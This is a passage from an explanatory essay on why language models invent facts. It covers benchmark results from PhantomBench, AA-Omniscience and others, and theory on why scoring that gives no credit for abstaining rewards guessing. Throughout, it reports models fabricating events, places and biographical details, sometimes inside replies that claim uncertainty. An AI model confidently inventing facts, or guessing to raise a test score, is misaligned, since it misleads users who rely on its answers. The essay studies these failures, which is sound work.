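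To invent entities, the program takes common two- or three-word patterns, such as "Battle for", and rarer, more specific words, such as "Wagner", from lists of real ones. It joins them to make names like the "Battle for Wagner". For technical terms, it cuts up real words and recombines the pieces. For example, it combines "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then replaces the first word of "nuclear chemistry" to make "entermolecule chemistry".

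This produced 109,573 candidates, some of which were bound to exist by chance. Jung and Gonen searched for all of them in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents, and removed the 28% that appeared at least once. They then thinned out the rest so that no pattern appeared more than 20 times.

A name can be missing from Dolma and still be real, so the researchers ran two further checks on a sample of 2,260 names. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with access to Google Search, flagged 104 as real. Another 156 appeared in Dolma in a slightly different form, though some of those forms referred to something else. Excluding either group changed no hallucination rate by more than 1.7 percentage points, so real names miscounted as invented had little effect on the results.

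It is less clear that the invented names sound like real ones. "Hama Battle of Fort" doesn't, and two people who rated a sample found the invented entities noticeably vaguer than rare real ones (2.6 against 3.6 on a five-point scale). Unconvincing names probably make the test easier, since models hallucinated more often about names that looked more plausible by various measures, although the correlations were weak, at around 0.2. A more convincing invented battle might well produce higher hallucination rates than Jung and Gonen found.

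Their hallucination rate is the share of replies in which the model does not abstain. They interpret abstention generously, counting any reply that expresses uncertainty, asks for context, suggests that the user has misspelled something or answers a corrected question. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the replies, and on a sample of 120 it agreed with four human judges about as well as they agreed with one another.

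### "Does it exist?" and "Where did it happen?"

Jung and Gonen asked about each name in several ways. Some questions left open whether the thing existed, while others assumed it did. They gave the full set of questions to six fairly small models whose weights anyone can download. On average, these models hallucinated in 16% of replies when asked whether the thing existed, and in 33% when asked what it was or meant.

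For the 1,168 invented historical events, the averages were 17% when the models were asked whether an event took place and 34% when they were asked where it took place. The events and models were the same in both cases, so the wording must have caused the difference.

The gap is much wider for some models. The table gives the rates Jung and Gonen report for a subset of 1,200 invented entities, which they also tested on larger and commercial models.

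| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When was it? | Where was it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4% | 16% | 12% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14% | 38% | 26% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9% | 31% | 14% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |

GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, wrongly confirmed that an invented thing existed 5% of the time. When asked where such a thing was, it answered 80% of the time. It evidently could have abstained on most of these names, since it did so when asked directly whether they existed. Every model in the table abstained at least some of the time, although the ICRC's notice says chatbots cannot.

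One of the invented events is the "Delta Air train crash". Asked only where it happened, Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York, and added that it is also called the "North Tarrytown train disaster". A reader might have been suspicious because Delta is an airline, but the second name makes the event sound better documented.

This fits the way a language model continues text. People rarely ask where something happened unless it did happen, so in written text a place name usually follows that question, while "no" is an ordinary answer to "does it exist?"

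The presumption that the thing exists can't be the whole explanation, because "When was it?" makes the same presumption as "What is it?" but led to fewer hallucinations with every model in the table. Jung and Gonen suggest that a question about a date allows fewer acceptable answers than an open question about meaning. They also found high rates for other open questions, such as what a term's main advantages are. Llama 3.1 8B reversed the usual pattern on technical terms. It answered that 14% of the invented terms existed but gave a date of origin for only about 1%.

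Programming requests show a similar effect. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models 270 impossible programming tasks, many of them impossible because they called for software that does not exist. Hallucinations were 21 points more common when the request presented the task as routine work than when it asked a question. The models also detected 86% of misspelled package names but accepted 94% of correctly spelled fictional ones, apparently because the spelling gave no sign of an error.

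### False claims inside answers that abstain

Two other models at first did better than Gemma with the Delta crash. Mistral 7B replied that the incident was not widely known, but then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport on 1 November 2017. Qwen 3 8B replied that no such event seemed to be well documented, but then said that a train derailment near Atlanta airport had briefly grounded a Delta plane in 2017. Jung and Gonen mark both incidents as hallucinations.

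To see how common this is, they read 64 replies that the judge had classified as abstentions. Of these, 23 made specific claims about related subjects, and 11 of the 23 contained something false or nonexistent. Those 11 replies are 17% of the sample, but with only 64 replies the true share could be from about 10% to 28%.

The published hallucination rates therefore miss some fabrications. Users may also find these harder to spot, because a chatbot that has just said it has no information about one event seems more trustworthy when it describes another.

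### Larger, reasoning and cautious models

Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models invented less only up to a point, although they might be expected to know more about what exists. When models were asked where an invented entity was, the rate of invention fell from 33% for the 1.7B model to 16% for the 14B model, then rose to 43% for the 32B model.

Llama's rate on the same question rose from 4% for the 8B model to 36% for the 70B model. This is weaker evidence about the effect of size, because the 70B model is from a later release (3.3 instead of 3.1) and may have had different post-training.

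Dasu and colleagues found that larger models hallucinated less often, but the difference was smaller when requests involved plausible things that did not exist. When requests were impossible in theory or contradicted themselves, models with 7 billion parameters or fewer hallucinated in 84% of replies, compared with 32% for models with 80 billion or more. For plausible but nonexistent packages and features, the rate fell only from 88% to 61%. The largest model, with 671 billion parameters, hallucinated on all 22 requests for nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages.

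They conclude that larger models are better at recognising what is impossible, but not at recognising what merely doesn't exist. Their evidence comes from programming, but the same distinction could explain why GPT-4 passed the test with Watt and Nietzsche while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much newer model, gave a location for a third of the entities in PhantomBench. A model can work out from general knowledge that two lifetimes don't overlap, but to recognise that there was no Dock Hill miners' strike, it would have to detect that its training data contained no such event.

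Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, also did badly in PhantomBench. A 32B version of DeepSeek-R1 gave a location for 64% of the invented entities, and GPT-OSS 20B did so for 80%. These results may be a side effect of how developers train models to reason.

When Jung and Gonen raised GPT-OSS's reasoning setting from low to medium, the rate fell from 80% to 68%. But at medium, the model ran out of space before finishing almost half of its replies, and the researchers could count only the finished ones. If it would have got the unfinished questions wrong, the rate did not really improve.

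The models with the lowest rates did well partly because they were more cautious in general. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B abstained most often on invented names, but they also tended to abstain more than other models on common real ones. A user who asks mostly about real events might prefer a model that answers more questions, even if it also invents more.

Jung and Gonen also asked models about rare real things, which occur no more than 15 times in Dolma. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the abstention rates for rare and invented things had a correlation of 0.777, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. The correlation between invented and common things was only 0.306. If abstention depended only on a model's general caution, the two correlations should have been about equal.

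A language model therefore has trouble distinguishing something that barely appears in its training text from something that never appears. This supports Makhortykh's explanation of "data voids", and it is another reason to check a chatbot's claim that a source doesn't exist.

Rates can differ even when their correlation is 0.777, so PhantomBench's percentages can't be read as error rates for obscure history.

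These figures are for models answering from memory. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots that search the web first decline to answer more often when asked about invented names, probably because the search finds nothing. They expect searching to help less with rare things, for which it may find a few results, and in languages other than English.

### Invented people and little-known people

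PhantomBench doesn't show how often chatbots invent people. To protect privacy, Jung and Gonen removed personal names from one of its sources, a set of questions about Wikipedia subjects called PopQA. A made-up name like "Thomas Keller" would also be hard to use, because many real people have it and most of them don't appear in any public collection of text. The people in HALoGEN are real and only their meetings are invented, so neither test includes an invented person like General Fenwright.

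Another approach is to ask about a real person who seldom appears in a model's training data, and have that person mark the answers. In *MonperrusBench*, the software researcher Martin Monperrus (2026) gave dozens of models the same short request for his biography and counted the false statements.

Thirteen models made no errors, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Grok 4 made nine, including false claims that he had won awards and was interested in photography. Qwen3-32B made up a title for his thesis, as three chatbots did for Adam Kalai's dissertation. The open model GPT-OSS 20B made at least ten errors, including an invented timeline.

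These figures are error counts rather than rates, so they depend on how much a model writes. GPT-OSS 20B wrote eight times as much as GPT-5 nano, which made no errors. Qwen3-235B replied that no widely recognised figure had that name. Monperrus accepts this as true but regards it as a different kind of failure, since the reply gave the user no information about him.

The test covered only one person and one request, which is too little to rank the models reliably. Still, several models wrote a biography of a little-known researcher without inventing anything, which ChatGPT failed to do for the Prospect columnist.

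### Why models can pass a history exam and still invent history

On history questions that do have answers, hallucination rates vary widely between models. In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) put 827 Arabic questions to 17 models. About 240 were historical, meaning they required knowledge of people or events from before 1999. On these, GPT-5 hallucinated 29% of the time, GPT-4o 42%, and Noon, a model built for Arabic, 90%.

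People rather than another model marked the answers. As Kim and colleagues recommend, they did not count "I don't know" or a hedged wrong answer as a hallucination. The 29% for GPT-5 therefore includes only false answers presented as fact.

But Alansari and Luqman deliberately chose questions that models get wrong. They tried 1,153 questions on the 17 models and kept only the 327 on which at least three models had hallucinated. They then wrote 500 more of the kinds that models had got wrong. Some of these contain a false premise, such as the question of which year Mohammed Abdu sang with Umm Kulthum, when the two singers never performed together. The figures are useful for comparing models, but they are a poor guide to how often GPT-5 would be wrong about history in an ordinary Arabic conversation.

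In *Lost in Historical Time*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models the history papers from the 2023 to 2025 Matura, the Polish school-leaving exam. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while human candidates averaged 44.1%. Even the weakest model did at least as well as 94% of the candidates.

The models may have seen some of the answers in training, because the papers and official solutions are online. Trzoss and colleagues can't exclude this but doubt that it explains much. The models did worst on questions about Poland under communism, which should have been no harder than the rest if the models had memorised the solutions.

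Models that come close to full marks on this exam can still describe battles that never happened, because every exam question has an answer and a candidate never needs to say that the thing in question does not exist. A model that answered everything, and was right 96% of the time when there was a right answer, would score 96% on the exam and fabricate an answer to every question about an invented battle. The exam also gives no marks for abstaining, which creates the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe.

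The exam is easier in other ways too. Apart from the essays, its tasks come with source material, such as texts, maps, photographs or tables, so the model has less to recall. It also covers what schools teach, which is almost bound to be well documented. HalluScore provides no such material with its questions and leaves out most of the ones that models found easy.

Some of the mistakes in the exam resemble invention. In one question, the models had to pick the earliest written of several documents. Most recognised the documents but put them in the wrong order. According to Trzoss and colleagues, the models in such cases went by what the documents described rather than when they were written. In other answers, the models named the right people or ideas but placed them in the wrong period.

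The models also tended to agree with claims in the exam questions. Some essay topics state a thesis that the candidate is supposed to argue against, and GPT-5.4 failed to do so in 67% of its attempts. This looks similar to accepting that a train crash happened because the question mentions it, though nobody has shown that the two have the same cause. Essays that argued the wrong side scored only 0.01 points less, out of 15, than those that argued the right one.

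### Current models, and what a hallucination rate divides by

For the newest models, the most useful comparison comes from a company that tests AI systems. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests how well models recall facts in fields including law, health, business and the humanities. The questions have real answers, so a wrong reply is more often a wrong detail than an invented entity. Artificial Analysis publishes three figures for each model:

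accuracy = correct answers ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

net score = 100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

The hallucination rate excludes correct answers and describes only what a model does when it fails to give one, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of the model's answers are wrong.

Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's current model, has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The difference between the two implies that it answered about 12% of questions wrongly. It failed to answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate must be about 57% (12 out of 21), or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding.

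Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of only 4%, so at most about 4% of all its replies are wrong. But its net score is no higher than 64, because Fable 5.2, at different settings, holds the top three net scores, and the lowest of these is 64. Argon therefore answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly. On most of the rest it abstained or gave a partial answer.

| Model | Test version | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of those not answered correctly |
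|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | v1.1 | at most about 66% | at most about 4% | 4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1 | 67% | about 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5 | v1 | 65% | about 22% | 64% |

The figures for the two older models come from Artificial Analysis (2026), except the share of all questions answered wrongly, which is calculated from the other two columns. Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers than Fable 5 but also more wrong ones, and their net scores were level. The upper half of the table isn't comparable with the lower half because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. The Claude figures also include some answers from a different model. In its June tests of Fable 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that a safety mechanism had passed about 8% of tasks to Claude Opus 4.8.

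Which model is better depends on the use. Someone looking up facts they can easily check may prefer Fable 5.2, which answers more of them correctly. A librarian who must spend a day searching the boxes for each invented letter is better off with Argon, which tends to abstain.

But a low hallucination rate alone doesn't make a model useful. LFM3-1.7B has the lowest rate after the Gemini models, at 8%. It is a tiny model that declines to answer when it lacks the information, which presumably happens often.

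Models have improved quickly on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced it in November 2025, even the best models had net scores only slightly above 0, meaning they gave almost as many wrong answers as correct ones.

OpenAI's models have improved too. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, had a hallucination rate of 51% on the first version of the test. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a rate of 92%, which means it almost never abstained when it lacked the right answer.

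OpenAI's own figure for Astra was far lower. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), the company first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% in its launch announcement, then revised it to 2% about three hours later. It revised Sol's rate from 12.2% to 9.4% at the same time. OpenAI said it had made fixes so the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the models' performance.

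Even the original 4.2% is far below 51%. AA-Omniscience uses difficult questions and calculates its rate only from those the model failed to answer correctly. A test that used easier questions, or calculated its rate from all answers, would give a much lower figure for the same model.

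## The statistical theory of why language models make things up

The tests with invented names suggest that language models have trouble telling things that barely appear in their training text from things that never appear. Statistical theory gives a reason to expect this of any model that learns by imitating text, whatever its design. The best-known argument is in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues. The paper argues that pretraining produces a model that makes things up even if every sentence in the training text is true. It also argues that post-training could remove much of this, but that the tests developers compete on give no points for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores better. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the argument for the journal Nature and adds an experiment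 with four commercial models.

### Writing true statements and recognising them

The claim about pretraining rests on a comparison between writing a true statement and judging whether a given statement is true, which seems easier. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that wrote only true statements could also judge statements well, provided it is calibrated in a sense explained below. So where statements can't be judged well, a calibrated model must write some falsehoods.

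The theory starts with all the plausible statements of some kind, such as those that give a person's birthday. Each one is either valid or an error, and "I don't know" counts as valid. Half of the statements given to the judge come from the same source as the training text, which the theory assumes to be free of errors, and the other half are errors picked at random.

A language model can act as the judge because it gives every statement a probability. If there are E possible errors, the model accepts a statement when its probability is above 1/E and otherwise rejects it. The theorem is then:

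error rate ≥ 2 × judging error − V/E − δ

The error rate is the chance that a statement the model writes is an error, and the judging error is the share of the mixture that it misjudges. V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of possible errors, so V/E is tiny when errors far outnumber valid statements. The last term, δ (delta), measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between how often the model writes one of the statements it would accept and how often the source writes one of those same statements.

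The 2 comes from the two ways a judge can go wrong. One is to accept an error. The mixture contains any particular error with probability 1/(2E), but the model accepts only statements to which it assigns a probability above 1/E, so it writes each wrongly accepted error at least twice as often as it appears in the mixture.

It may also reject a true statement. Suppose that true statements the model would reject make up 40% of what the source produces. They make up 20% of the mixture, since only half of the mixture comes from the source. If δ is zero, 40% of what the model writes also consists of statements it would reject. Each true statement among these has a probability of at most 1/E, so together the true ones make up at most V/E of what the model writes. The rest of the 40% must be errors.

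For a single unknown birthday, the theorem's lower bound is very close to the actual error rate. Suppose the training text leaves out a certain woman's birthday. One date is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information about the date gives each one a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and therefore misjudges half of the mixture. Since it accepts nothing, δ is zero, and the theorem gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A date picked at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

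If the same model always answers "I don't know", it makes no errors. The theorem accounts for this through δ, which is 1 here because the source always gives a date and the model never does. The right-hand side then falls below zero, so the theorem allows any error rate, including zero.

### Why pretraining leads to calibration

The argument therefore depends on whether δ is small. A weather forecaster is usually called calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Kalai and colleagues require agreement at only one cut-off, a much weaker condition that even a model that knows nothing can meet by giving every statement the same probability.

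They expect a small δ after pretraining because pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that actually occurs. If the model wrote the accepted statements less often than the source does, it could improve its score by raising all their probabilities together, and if it wrote them too often, by lowering them. Training that keeps making such improvements will push δ towards zero. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions provide some direct evidence, showing good calibration in the base model and worse calibration after post-training.

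Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a calibrated model copies how often that response appears, which isn't the same as abstaining when it lacks the answer. If a tenth of the birthday questions in the text are answered with "I don't know", a base model can give that response a tenth of the time for people it has never read about and still invent dates the rest of the time.

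### Facts that appear only once

Alan Turing found a way to use what a text contains to estimate what it leaves out. Applied to a model's training text, his method estimates how often the model will face a question whose answer was missing from that text. The estimate is the share of the text made up of items that occur exactly once.

A training text might contain only ten statements about birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give Napoleon's, and the other two give the birthdays of two different village mayors. Because two of the ten statements are about people mentioned only once, the estimated chance that the next statement from the same source would be about somebody new is 20%. Kalai and colleagues call the share of these one-off statements the singleton rate. It is a share of statements rather than people, so it is 20% here even though half of the four people appear only once.

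For facts that follow no pattern, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, ln is the natural logarithm, and E is now the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. If 20% of birthday statements are singletons, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

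The guaranteed minimum is close to 20% only when N, the number of training examples, is very large. With a billion examples and δ at zero, the formula subtracts 0.5 points for the second term and 0.5 for the third, leaving roughly 19%. With a million examples, the third term alone subtracts nearly 12 points, and the minimum drops below 8%.

The unavoidable errors concern people whose birthdays the text never gave. The singletons only help to estimate how many such people there are, and a model could memorise the two mayors' birthdays perfectly. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises everything it has read and picks a random date for everyone else. Its error rate is almost exactly s, so no higher minimum can hold in general.

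The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treats a birthday missing from the training text as if it were drawn at random after training. This works because the model would turn out the same whatever the birthday was. No judge does better on average than a coin toss when the date is drawn afterwards.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in controlled simulations. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. When they deliberately worsened calibration by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, hallucination fell by half in some cases. Both findings fit the formula, in which a larger δ lowers the minimum hallucination rate.

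### How far the assumptions hold

The singleton result assumes that each right answer is random and unconnected with the others. Birthdays nearly fit this assumption, but historical facts often don't. A general who fought at Waterloo in 1815 cannot have died in 1810, and his name is a clue to his nationality. Such patterns narrow the choice and let a model guess better than chance, although they rarely determine an exact date.

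The theory also assumes that users ask about things in the same proportions as they appear in the training text, which may not be true. A genealogist who asks only about obscure ancestors will encounter many more missing facts than we would expect from s, while someone who asks about presidents and capitals will encounter hardly any.

The theory also makes two optimistic assumptions, that the training text contains no errors and that each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates when these assumptions fail. This is plausible for false statements in the training text, which a model can repeat.

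The theory explains invented books and articles less well. People publicise what they publish, so a real title tends to appear in several places, such as the author's website, a CV and other people's references. The singleton rate should therefore be low, yet invented references are among the most familiar hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum hallucination rate. They suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a catalogue, however often the training text repeats each entry.

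The theory's clearest example of a poor model is the trigram model, popular in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two before it. For both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", the model uses only the words "out of". It therefore has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", and must be wrong at least half the time. More training text would not help. Modern models use far more than two words of context, but they have other limitations. DeepSeek-V3, which receives words in chunks rather than letters, counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten attempts, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and found the one D.

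This second explanation, that the model stores titles badly, is less satisfying than the singleton rate. We can count how often a title appears in a text, but the storage explanation doesn't predict much until somebody works out how the model stores titles.

### Why guessing gets the better score

Post-training can still teach a chatbot to abstain instead of inventing a birthday, and many models do abstain some of the time. According to Kalai and colleagues, the way developers measure progress keeps models from abstaining more often.

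On a test that gives one point for a right answer and no penalty for a wrong one, a model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer with factual errors could get 5 or 6.

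The results of two OpenAI models show how this affects a ranking. Kalai and colleagues gave both models the 4,326 short factual questions in a test called SimpleQA. The last column, calculated from the other columns, subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a 1-point penalty, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
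| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

The o4-mini model scored higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it answered more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. Its lead came from guessing. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

### Scoring with a confidence target

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors and state the penalty in the question. The test tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above some target t. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t). If the model has a chance p of being right, its average score for answering is

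p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore improves the expected score only when the model is more likely to be right than the target requires. The table shows the average score for answering at three levels of confidence.

| Target t | Cost of an error | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
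| 0 (ordinary test) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but this is a misprint, since 0.75/0.25 is 3.) The "net score" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses the penalty in the second row. That penalty encourages a model to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, a threshold that may be fine for a pub quiz but too low for a librarian looking for a letter.

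India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT have already used penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should tell the model the penalty, and that developers should build penalties into the main tests rather than into another hallucination test that few people look at. When the penalty is stated, one model can be best under every scoring rule by adjusting how often it abstains, whereas with an unstated penalty, a model that often abstains and one that rarely does can each be best under some rule.

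In the Nature version, Kalai and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared each model's ordinary answers with a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The safeguard lowered every model's score on ordinary accuracy by 3 to 13 points out of 100. When the question included a stated 1-point penalty, the safeguard raised every score by 3 to 12 points.

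This is stronger evidence for penalties than for announcing them. When the researchers applied the 1-point penalty without telling the models, the safeguard again raised all four scores, by between 7 and 23 points, so a developer would still have had reason to adopt it. Announcing the penalty did help the models without the safeguard. GPT-5's score rose from 5 to 18, presumably because it abstained more.

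The researchers also report that with open scoring the safeguard helps even when errors carry no penalty. That comparison isn't quite fair, because when there was no penalty they replaced the safeguard with a different procedure, in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question. So a model's confidence can be far too high even when it has been given the scoring rules.

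*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) instead leaves the scoring rule unannounced, to measure how products behave as sold. It tests products that look up documents before answering. The penalty for a wrong answer is 4, which makes answering worthwhile only above 80% confidence. Users rarely state a confidence target, so unannounced scoring is closer to everyday use, an advantage Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. An announced penalty is better for testing whether a model can be cautious when asked.

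### Does test scoring really shape the models?

Guessing certainly maximises the score on an ordinary test. It is less certain that this is why chatbots guess, because a test score can change a model only if it influences training. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use scores throughout development to choose data, designs and training methods. This is surely true to some extent, but neither version of their paper includes an experiment that trains one model under ordinary scoring and another with penalties for wrong answers to measure how much the penalties reduce guessing.

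The link is more direct when the test itself supplies the training reward. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes this point about four tests that offer no reward for abstaining. It calls these the dominant tests, although all four date from 2019 to 2021. It also notes that guessing is strictly better than abstaining on a multiple-choice test, where even a blind guess has a decent chance of being right, but on an open question guessing is better only if the model has some idea of the answer. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) supports the link between reward and guessing, reporting that a small model abstained much more often when its training reward credited stated uncertainty.

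Reward models may push chatbots to make things up more than test scores do. A reward model is a separate program, often used in post-training, that imitates human ratings, and changing every public test would not change what it rewards. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if a reward model favours long and confident answers, training will push the chatbot towards detailed fabrications.

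Developers have also reduced hallucinations while the old tests were still in use. GPT-5-mini abstained on most SimpleQA questions even though this lowered its accuracy, and OpenAI released it anyway. The incentive to guess is real, but developers can resist it. Three of the 2025 paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and a company that size sets its own training rewards and doesn't have to wait for the leaderboards to change.

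In *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), Ackermann and Emanuilov reject the incentive argument altogether and blame the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They argue that a transformer cannot withhold an answer because it must always produce another token. They say it has no internal record of what it has learned, and its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text rather than whether a claim is true. Where there is little text on a subject, it produces something that merely sounds right. They conclude that only an outside fact-checker can stop hallucination, and report that theirs, called a Licensing Oracle, prevented all false answers in their experiments.

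Like Ackermann and Emanuilov, Kalai and colleagues expect base models to invent things where the training text is sparse, and they don't blame that on test scores. The two groups disagree about whether post-training can teach a model to abstain at the right moments. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn "I don't know" as another pattern of words, but they think the model has no basis for determining when to use it.

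The evidence is against them on this. The four models in the Nature experiment abstained more often as the stated target rose. GPT-5-mini's error rate was 56 points lower than o4-mini's, while its accuracy was less than 5 points lower. Abstaining at random could hardly have produced that result. A model's probabilities can help it decide when to abstain even if they don't amount to knowledge in any deep sense. The success of an outside checker also gives their case little support, since it shows that one method works, not that all the others fail. They are right that these signals are unreliable, as the negative scores at high penalties confirm.

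### In what sense hallucination is inevitable

Several papers claim to prove that hallucination is inevitable, but Kalai and colleagues say in OpenAI's summary of their work that it isn't, because models can abstain when uncertain. The proofs can all be correct because they use different requirements for a model and don't all define hallucination the same way.

The statistical line of work began with Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). It showed that a calibrated model must hallucinate at roughly the rate of the missing mass, the share of the source that is missing from the training text. The model in this version only produced statements. The 2025 paper added questions and the option to abstain.

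Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, find that giving up calibration isn't enough to stop a model from hallucinating unless the model also stops saying anything new. They define "innovation" as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training text. Under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, a model that hallucinates must be innovating, and one that innovates will very probably hallucinate. Das and Srivastava show that this holds however large the training text is, whereas Kalai and Vempala's basic result grew weaker as the text grew, which left open the possibility that enough data would end hallucination.

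This is less bleak than it sounds, because the framework says a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even a true one. The framework also assumes that true statements are very rare among all possible ones, and that the training text gives no hint about which unseen statements are true. That is reasonable for birthdays. But a model can work out from the dates of their lives that Watt and Nietzsche never met, even if no text says so, and new statements inferred this way need not be false.

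*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) bases its conclusion on the theory of what computers can compute. Cossio traces the proof to a standard technique called diagonalization. In a simplified version, all possible language models are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and so are the questions. An answer key then makes the right answer to question 1 something other than model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong, the one with its own number.

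The proof needs no assumption about training data and applies to every design. But it shows that errors exist, not that they are common, so even a model that was wrong once in a trillion answers would satisfy it. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes a similar point in its title. It is also unclear how a proof that relies on an answer key written to make language models fail applies to errors in a dead general's biography.

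Xu and colleagues define a hallucination as any disagreement with the answer key, so answering "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever the key contains an answer. Under the more usual definition, avoiding hallucination is easy. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a small database of facts and a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, and it answers "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is too limited to be of much use.

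The remaining approach is to study what a model leaves out when it avoids errors so carefully. In *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas consider a program that is given examples from an unknown "language", meaning any set of acceptable strings, and must produce new ones from the same set. If the set were all true sentences about Napoleon's officers, a program could avoid false ones by producing endless true sentences about Marshal Ney alone. Researchers call such narrow output mode collapse. To cover all the officers, the program would have to risk producing false sentences. Kalavasis and colleagues show that, for many kinds of language, a program that goes beyond its examples must either produce some invalid strings or miss part of the set.

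How much error a program has to accept depends on the language. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for every rate of hallucination there is a collection of languages that a program can generate at that rate but not at any lower one. It leaves open when a program can gain breadth by accepting more errors, which is an important question for chatbot developers. This line of work also mostly ignores computing time, so even its positive results may describe programs that would take too long to run.

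Abstaining can also be seen as a kind of narrowness. A chatbot that answers only questions about famous people and declines the rest avoids inventing birthdays by covering fewer people. Hallucination is therefore avoidable for a model that may decline to answer, but inevitable for one that must answer everything or imitate the whole range of human text. The theorems do not establish how many good answers a real chatbot would have to give up to avoid hallucinating. If it could tell exactly which facts it had learned, it would lose none, since it would abstain only where it would otherwise have been wrong.

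### What the theory leaves out

The theorems divide answers into right, wrong and "I don't know". A biography with one wrong date counts as an error, just as a biography of a man who never lived does. Hedged answers and ambiguous questions fit badly into this scheme. In one of Kalai and colleagues' examples, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones, and nothing in the question or the answer reveals the mistake.

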